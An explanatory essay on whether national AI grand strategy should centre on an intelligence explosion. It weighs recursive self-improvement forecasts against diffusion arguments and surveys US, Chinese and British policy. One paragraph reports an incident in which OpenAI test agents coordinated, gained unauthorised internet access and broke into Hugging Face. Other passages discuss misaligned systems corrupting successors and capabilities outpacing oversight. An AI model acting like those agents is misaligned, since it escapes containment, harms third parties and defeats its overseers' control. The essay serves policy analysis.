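# Should national AI grand strategy be built around a possible intelligence explosion?

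## What it means to plan national policy around an intelligence explosion

A grand strategy is a state's long-term plan for using its economic, military and diplomatic means to achieve its main goals. During the Cold War, the United States directed its alliances, weapons programmes and foreign aid toward one aim, containing the Soviet Union. Some strategists now want to make artificial intelligence similarly central. They expect AI systems to take over AI research, after which progress could accelerate so sharply that the leading state might leave all others behind. Their critics also expect AI to transform economies, but slowly, as electricity did, while firms, schools and armies learn to use it.

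The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965 (Chow 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). Good imagined a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better successor, which could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. An intelligence explosion is the sharp, sustained acceleration of AI progress that would follow if this loop were strong enough. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, roughly describe it as advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less.

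### Automated research, explosion and superintelligence

Good's argument started from a machine that already surpassed people at everything. In the current argument, an AI system needs to be good only at AI research to start the loop. It might reach that point before it becomes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI research is easier to automate than most work because it happens mostly on computers and often has clear measures of success.

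Automating AI research would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. Even if AI systems did all the work of a laboratory's researchers, progress could continue at its old pace if each discovery were harder to make than the last, or if experiments had to wait for compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI). Engineers have long used better computer chips to design the next generation of chips, and this feedback loop has not led to runaway progress. Chan and colleagues think the AI loop may differ because AI could replace a growing share of the human work in it. They focus on software because a laboratory can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware must first be manufactured.

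An intelligence explosion might not produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Progress could stop accelerating before then. The explosion could also produce systems that are superhuman in mathematics and hacking, where a computer can check results quickly, but much weaker in biology, where a test may take weeks in a laboratory. Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion, after enough years of steady progress. If a government plans for "advanced AI" without specifying which of these events it means, it leaves unclear how much time it expects to have.

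Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across an economy, a government or an army. It tends to be slow for a general-purpose technology, one that improves many sectors and needs complementary changes in each. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and their workers' tasks around them. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, applies the same sequence to AI. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Early adoption begins when individuals use such products to make simple apps, and adaptation comes later, as people change what they do. Progress in invention does not determine how fast the later steps happen.

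### Four premises

A forecast about AI laboratories is not yet a strategy for a state. The case for building national policy around an intelligence explosion needs four premises:

1. AI will soon automate AI research, and AI progress will then accelerate sharply.
2. The new capability will quickly become economic and military power.
3. Rivals will not catch up in time.
4. Governments must act before they know whether all this is true, and in ways that the diffusion view would not recommend.

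If premise 2 is false, a country may have the best models in the world while its hospitals, factories and army carry on much as before. Premise 3 concerns catch-up time, how long a rival needs to match a capability after the leader reaches it. How much a six-month lead matters depends on how much AI improves in that time. If those six months hold several years' worth of progress, the lead might become a decisive advantage, large enough for one state to impose its will on all rivals. But a rival that can copy or steal the leader's methods may start its own intelligence explosion soon afterwards.

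Premise 4 has two halves. The first is about timing. If laws and institutions take years to build and an explosion takes months, a government that waits for proof will act too late. The second, which gets too little attention, is about whether the two views of AI call for different policies. Stronger defences for computer networks are worth having on either view. A government has to choose between the views only when it considers a policy it would regret if AI turned out to spread like electricity, such as putting much of the nation's compute into a single secret project. Someone can therefore think an intelligence explosion is likely and still oppose a grand strategy built around it.

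### Where the main authors stand

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts all four premises in *Situational Awareness* (2024), but he accepts the third only on the condition that the leader keeps rivals from stealing its models and methods. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), consider the first two premises serious enough to plan around. They doubt that any state could hold its lead without interference, because a rival that expected to lose would sabotage the leading project. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects the second premise in the form the strategy needs. He argues that lasting power goes to the state that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely, which may not be the state that invented it.

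The fullest rival position comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use the phrase "normal technology" to describe today's AI, to predict how it will develop, and to prescribe how society should handle it. The description groups today's systems with electricity and the internet, which Narayanan and Kapoor also count as normal despite their enormous effects. For the foreseeable future, they expect no separate, highly autonomous species of machine, and they regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, as incoherent. They recommend that governments make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal and rely on resilience against catastrophic risks, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from harms that nobody foresaw. Someone could accept the description but doubt the prediction, or accept both and still find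 the prescription too relaxed given what is at stake if the prediction fails.

Five months later Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They argue that a long causal chain connects a gain in capability to its effect on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Each link gives firms, courts and regulators a chance to shape the outcome. They reject a fast takeoff, so they also deny premise 1. But they intend their argument to hold even if AI does improve itself, because many limits on its power are outside the system and better technical design cannot remove them. They therefore mainly dispute premise 2, and evidence that AI research is speeding up does not answer that objection.

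They support the causal chain with a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, of how the technology would look by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor found the technical predictions "eerily accurate" and the predictions about society mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. One forecaster's record is thin evidence, but it illustrates that a person can foresee how models will develop and still misjudge what people will do with them.

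An incident in 2026 casts further doubt on the claim that risks arise only at deployment. OpenAI had given about 1,200 internal agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. No customer was using the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running agents on a test is already a kind of deployment, and that better containment is the sort of external limit they have in mind. That answer seems fair, but it means control is needed inside the laboratory, before any product exists, so the long causal chain is less reassuring than it was supposed to be.

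### The warning of September 2026

The paper by Chan and colleagues, which appeared on 28 September 2026, is the most prominent statement of premise 1 so far. Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity and that a programme on AI policy at the University of Cambridge published the paper.

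They expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. With only broad human oversight, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August. They tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Once systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

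The paper is more careful about the explosion itself. It calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and judges that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to trigger one. Its concern is that AI may advance faster than institutions can respond. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time. The paper also warns that humans who no longer do the research may lose the skill to oversee it, and that a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from its makers' intentions, could corrupt its successors.

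Chan and colleagues endorse the four premises only in part. They hold that an explosion could happen, not that it will. On premise 2, they accept that even superhuman systems may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and legal approval take time. On premise 3, they fear that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, but they add that the spread of capabilities to others could help preserve checks on power. They firmly support the first half of premise 4, arguing that governments must prepare in advance and activate those preparations as the evidence comes in.

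Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard measures of research automation to governments and outside auditors. Governments would develop ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period, and verify international agreements on the pace of progress. They would also draw up emergency plans and run war games. None of this requires a country to reach superintelligence first. The reporting rules would also help reduce uncertainty, which Narayanan and Kapoor put near the top of their list of policy goals. The two camps disagree about limits on development. Chan and colleagues themselves think a government could abuse such powers by holding back every company except one it favours.

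*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people cannot always leave the problems AI creates to future systems, because some of the useful work has to be done first. This answers a natural objection to preparing so early, which is that more capable AI will help to solve those problems. The essay also extends the task beyond aligning AI with human intentions to the whole range of upheavals that an intelligence explosion might bring.

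### What governments have assumed

In Washington, the assumptions have changed with the administration. Ben Buchanan, who was President Biden's special adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* in March 2025 that systems deserving the name AGI would quite likely arrive during Donald Trump's second term. The Biden White House had already named AI that develops better AI as a key concern in its National Security Memorandum on AI, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. This shows that officials took automated research, the first half of premise 1, seriously, but not that they had accepted the rest.

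In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration spoke of winning a race, but the means it proposed mostly suit the diffusion view: fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, wider adoption, and exports of American chips and models to allies. A month later David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, publicly rejected the idea of a rapid takeoff in which the leading model improves itself and leaves the others far behind, pointing out that the leading models were bunched close together. He was denying both premise 1 and premise 3, which shows that a government can talk of a race without believing in an explosion. His remarks are now poor evidence about automated research, because the sharp rise at Anthropic came the following year.

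On 29 September 2026, one day after the researchers' warning, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was also considering making the framework binding. The accord addresses how companies control their systems, which is part of what the 22 researchers wanted, but it does not include the legal reporting duty the researchers proposed.

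Trump issued an executive order that rebranded AI as "super intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The administration uses the term for all AI, including a program that sorts tax forms. The accord's title is therefore no sign that the administration accepts premise 1 or expects superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

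China's central policy is adoption. Under the "AI Plus" programme, launched by the State Council in August 2025, the government aims to raise the adoption rate of AI devices and agents in key areas above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. In *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, a *People's Daily* article on China's role in AI governance, Chen Zhimin (陈志敏, 2026) describes plans to continue in this direction during the current five-year period through open-source development, better industry data, and lower barriers for small firms and ordinary users. Chen also quotes President Xi Jinping's demand that AI always remain under human control.

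In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. In it, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warned that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. The journal's standing gives the warning some weight, but it is one sentence in a long essay that gives far more space to deepfakes, attacks on power grids, fragmented rules and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan recommends starting with cooperation on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health. He or she treats an intelligence explosion as a danger that states share, and offers no plan for reaching one first.

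A country's laboratories can pursue recursive self-improvement while its national policy focuses on something else. In China, Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's AI model, told an audience of policymakers and investors in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and that developers already saw a practical path to it, Chow reported. But industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus have pushed Chinese companies to compete on other kinds of progress, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026).

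Britain has shifted the focus of its AI policy from safety to adoption, and then partly back to safety. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international AI Safety Summit in 2023 and founded the body that is now the AI Security Institute. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, carried a notice that it did not represent government policy, and its outside reviewers included both Bengio and Narayanan. In January 2025 the next government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which focused on compute, public-sector use and economic growth.

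On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI capable of building itself without human control, which he called recursive self-improvement, was bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, and read from it in an exchange published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute found evidence that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models was accelerating development, but added that "how far this goes is highly uncertain". It also believed, again with high uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. The institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations", and there is no reliable proof that they will work on more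 powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Of the three governments, Britain's has come closest to accepting premise 1, though only as a possibility, and it clearly accepts the first half of premise 4. Burnham proposes to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for good, not harm. At home, the Prime Minister's Office has announced another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Much of that money is for resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor would also support. The guardrails include no plan for Britain to reach superintelligence first or to sabotage a state that tries.

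## Would AI that does AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* presented the best-known timetable for premise 1. Aschenbrenner extrapolated from growth in the compute behind the leading models and in the efficiency of their algorithms, each of which was increasing about threefold a year. He concluded that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. Laboratories would then run hundreds of millions of copies, which might make a decade of algorithmic progress, roughly a 100,000-fold gain, in a year or less. He expected a shortage of compute for experiments to slow the copies down, but not enough to prevent this acceleration.

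Coding agents have since brought automated research much closer. Whether automation would then fit a decade of progress into a year depends on how much each advance in AI speeds up the next. Economists describe this feedback with a short equation.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Let A be the level of software, measured by how much AI work a laboratory gets from a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers. How much this helps depends on λ, the return to research effort: doubling the effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. Against it works β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find: each doubling of A divides the pace by 2^β. With compute fixed and research fully automated, the result is

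growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c sets the starting pace. Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first doubling after automation takes six months.

| Case | λ | β | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 months | about 3 months | about 45 months |
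| r = 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| r = 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 6 months | about 15 months | about 100 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. In the accelerating case they arrive 15 months sooner than at a constant pace, and by the end software is improving only twice as fast as it was at the start. That acceleration is real but gradual. For a government, whether r is 1.2 or 1 may matter less than the starting pace, though people who argue over whether r is above or below 1 sometimes write as if everything depended on the answer.

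Aschenbrenner's projection shows why. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it doubles about every seven months. For efficiency to rise 100,000-fold within a year at r = 1.2, the first doubling after automation would have to take about five weeks, so automation would have to speed up progress roughly sixfold at once. With λ at 0.6, this takes about 20 times as much effective research effort. Chan and colleagues expect that one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, which makes a 20-fold increase look easy, but it is much harder if those researchers have to wait for chips or keep duplicating one another's work.

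We can estimate r from history. If software improved at a steady rate while research inputs grew, the extra inputs must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of inputs. If inputs had doubled every twelve months and software every ten, r would be 1.2. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) accepts that there will be no explosion on fixed inputs if software has grown more slowly than research inputs. But he argues that faster software growth does not imply there will be one.

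### Experiments and coordination

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. Under this formula, a laboratory that gets no more chips needs four times the labour to double its rate of discovery. Applying it to the example above halves λ from 0.6 to 0.3 and the ratio r from 1.2 to 0.6, so progress slows down instead of accelerating.

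That calculation probably understates the case for an intelligence explosion, because better software can reduce the compute each experiment needs and laboratories keep buying chips. It could also overstate the case, because the formula lets extra labour make up for missing compute without limit, and at some point even brilliant researchers need experimental results. Nobody has a good measurement of how far labour can replace compute.

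Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, describes another limit, which would remain even with plenty of compute. In standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs at once without shortening any single run.

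The researchers also have to avoid repeating each other. Copies of one model tend to share its biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But new copies can start with everything their predecessors knew, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once. After that, the number rises only as fast as someone invents better ways to divide and recombine the work.

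If those methods improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the ordinary model holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later and less steeply. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once, with no further acceleration. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents stop helping. The millions of researchers in the forecasts are the number of copies the chips could run. Until someone runs that experiment on a serious scale, that number could be a poor guide to how much research would get done.

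None of this limits the gains from making each AI researcher smarter or faster. Trammell points out that models could also improve their research judgement much more quickly than people do.

### What AI can do inside the laboratories

The companies' own figures are strongest on tasks with a fixed goal and a score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

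Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

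It is harder to judge how much all this speeds up a company. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. People can produce four times as much of what AI makes easy without doing their whole job four times as fast.

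OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finish real research tasks of this kind without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*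 (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that top researchers were using up to $23,000 of agent compute a day.

An AI system that fails more than half of the half-day tasks is still some way from running a laboratory. But the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work.

The models' weaknesses are clearest in tasks that require deciding what is worth doing. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One task was to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

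The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a skill that is hard to train. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction. An intelligence explosion without human involvement would require AI to make such choices repeatedly.

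Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgement is improving too. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked various models what they would have done next. Its best model's suggestion was judged better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had erred, and used another copy of Claude as the judge, these results are of little use for comparing models with people, but the rise from one model to the next is stronger evidence of improvement.

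### Is progress itself faster?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main results.

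The public part of the case depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

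Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the most important finding for premise 1, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts Anthropic removed. METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer there. Its judgement deserves weight, but outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust.

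The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024. Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by about as much. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

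This fits METR's lower figure for the whole industry and its admission that other factors helped at the start. It fits less well with METR's view that AI is the main reason the faster pace has lasted, but METR's grounds for that view are mostly redacted. The public record isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

METR's result is also not enough to show an explosion. If AI assistance raised c and r stayed at 1, the equation would give one lasting increase in speed. The pace would have to keep rising to show that r is above 1. Nostalgebraist reads the sparse data since the change as roughly a straight line, but a year is too short to tell whether the pace is still rising.

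Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws a more alarming conclusion from it. Training compute also drives progress, so for overall progress to double, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Because experiments also need compute, that would take about four to nine times the labour. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about twelve. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, a gain Anthropic probably could not have achieved by hiring any number of people. If such gains compound, the simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

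The same arithmetic can also be read as reassuring, because it takes ten times the labour to double the pace of progress, and further doublings would take far more. Whether AI can supply labour fast enough to overcome these diminishing returns is again the question about r.

Even without an explosion, the present pace of AI progress may already have passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it might imminently meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already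 crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Why the sceptics are not persuaded

Narayanan objected in September 2026 that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up progress. OpenAI largely agrees. In its September report, it warned that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably rise more slowly than its figures for code and experiments. METR's assessment weakens the objection as a reply to the claim that progress has sped up at all, but the objection still holds against predicting a date for automation directly from a chart of completed tasks.

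Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) challenges forecasts based on AI models' time horizons. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Anthropic cites a doubling about every four months, from four-minute software tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks two years later, and forecasters extend the trend. Naam compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google reported about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than forecast.

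Real research is messier than a benchmark, and Naam's comparison is good evidence that forecasts based on benchmarks predict progress too early. It also somewhat weakens METR's assessment, since the public part consists of benchmark scores. But a model that lags a forecast by a factor of 33 is only about five doublings behind, a delay of about 20 months if horizons in real work doubled every four months. Naam's case therefore depends more on the slower growth than on the size of the gap, and the evidence for slower growth covers only four months at one company.

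Models improve fastest where a computer can score the result, but critics argue that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to score. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) answers that the field already has good scores, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Others could be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open problems in mathematics it solves. Methods that raise one such score have often raised others. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation.

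Patel also answers the objection that progress depends on data, which AI cannot simply create. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better model designs did. Most of the better data came from improved filtering and model-generated text, which machine learning researchers can work on without expertise in any other subject. An AI that is good only at machine learning might therefore be enough to keep improving the data.

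This is a strong reply to the claim that AI research is too vague to automate, but it leaves out METR's finding that the models could not design any useful evaluations. So far, people have supplied the good scores. If models learn to exploit those, someone will have to invent better ones, which models still do badly. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and that people could only set directions while Claude did the rest, though human review might then become the bottleneck. A laboratory organised this way could move several times faster than today's without starting an intelligence explosion.

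### When might research be automated?

METR's assessment surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Several forecasters have since moved their predicted dates earlier.

Mowshowitz writes that a doubled pace in late 2026 is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and that on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could arrive in less than a year. Any error in METR's estimate carries over to forecasts built on it. AI would also have to improve a good deal first. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

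Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's internal figures and projected that research would be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Anthropic also describes a future in which the trend stalls, perhaps because more data and compute do not produce research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. The company considers this unlikely.

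These dates differ partly because they describe different events. OpenAI could have its supervised researcher on time in 2028 while people still set the research priorities and superintelligence remained years away. Much depends on the year after automation, when λ, β and the supply of chips for experiments would matter most. Nobody has yet measured any of these well enough to rule out either the year that Aschenbrenner projected or much slower progress.

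## Would a lead in AI turn into lasting national power?

Ding uses economic history to argue against premise 2. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) attributes the rise of leading economies more to adopting new technologies than to inventing them.

### Ding's theory and the American case

Even great success in one industry rarely changes which economy leads. In a 2024 interview with The New Bazaar, *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, Ding gives the example of Japan, which dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s and at one point came within 5% of American productivity. But Japan's service industries lagged, and the United States did better at putting computers to use across its whole economy.

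A general-purpose technology can change which countries are most powerful because it makes many industries more productive at once. Ding thinks no state can monopolise invention in a field that broad, so several countries will be near the frontier, and the country that gains most will be the one where people in factories and offices learn to use the technology. That depends on institutions that train large numbers of ordinary engineers, connect them to industry and standardise good practice, so that a company can apply a new method without employing its inventor.

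Between 1870 and 1914, the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. Electricity came too late to explain this, since most of its gains in factories arrived in the 1920s. Ding credits machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that manufacturers could assemble goods from interchangeable parts instead of filing each piece to fit. Yet the Americans were not the leading inventors. As Ding explains in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science and built very sophisticated machine tools of their own.

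The United States had more people who could use new machinery. The Morrill Act of 1862 paid for universities in every state, partly to teach the "mechanical arts". By Ding's account, the number of universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades, and many offered technical courses. Private centres such as the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia trained more engineers, and associations helped to link one industry with another. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty but taught them mainly theory, gave them weak links to factories and was slower to standardise.

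This is good evidence that the best inventor need not win. It is weaker evidence that engineering schools caused the American rise, because the United States also had abundant raw materials and a home market growing faster than Britain's. The shift also took about forty years, and a theory of which economy leads a generation later gives little guidance on what a state could do with a six-month lead in a new weapon.

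### If AI can do the work of adoption

Ding argues that earlier technologies spread slowly because too few people could fit them to a particular business. Unlike a steam engine, AI that matched a good engineer could do this work itself, by studying a firm's records, writing the software it needed and teaching the staff to use it. The country that built such a system would get the equivalent of millions of ordinary engineers along with the invention, and the distinction between inventing a technology and adopting it would matter much less.

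In the New Bazaar interview, Ding called a version of this objection reasonable, but replied that commercial use would be messier than it assumes, because people would still have to monitor and deploy the systems and organisations would still have to change. He also accepted that the scarce skill might be communicating with AI, in which case the number of trained engineers would matter less.

The reply is strongest where something other than a lack of skill slows adoption. A hospital cannot hand diagnosis to an AI system until a regulator approves it and someone settles who is liable for its mistakes. A carmaker that wants robots has to buy them, and perhaps build a new plant. More capable AI can prepare the application or design the plant, but it cannot shorten a two-year clinical trial to a month.

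These obstacles are not equally strong in every case. A government can suspend its own rules in an emergency, and a new company has no old departments to reorganise. An intelligence agency that wants to break into foreign networks needs neither a licence nor a factory. Even with superintelligence, Ding's theory therefore probably holds for some time in medicine and manufacturing, but it is much less secure for hacking, which a state might use to gain a quick advantage over a rival.

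### How far AI has spread

Surveys differ on whether the United States or China is ahead in AI adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three of these surveys, the newest from November 2025.

| Survey | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
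| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

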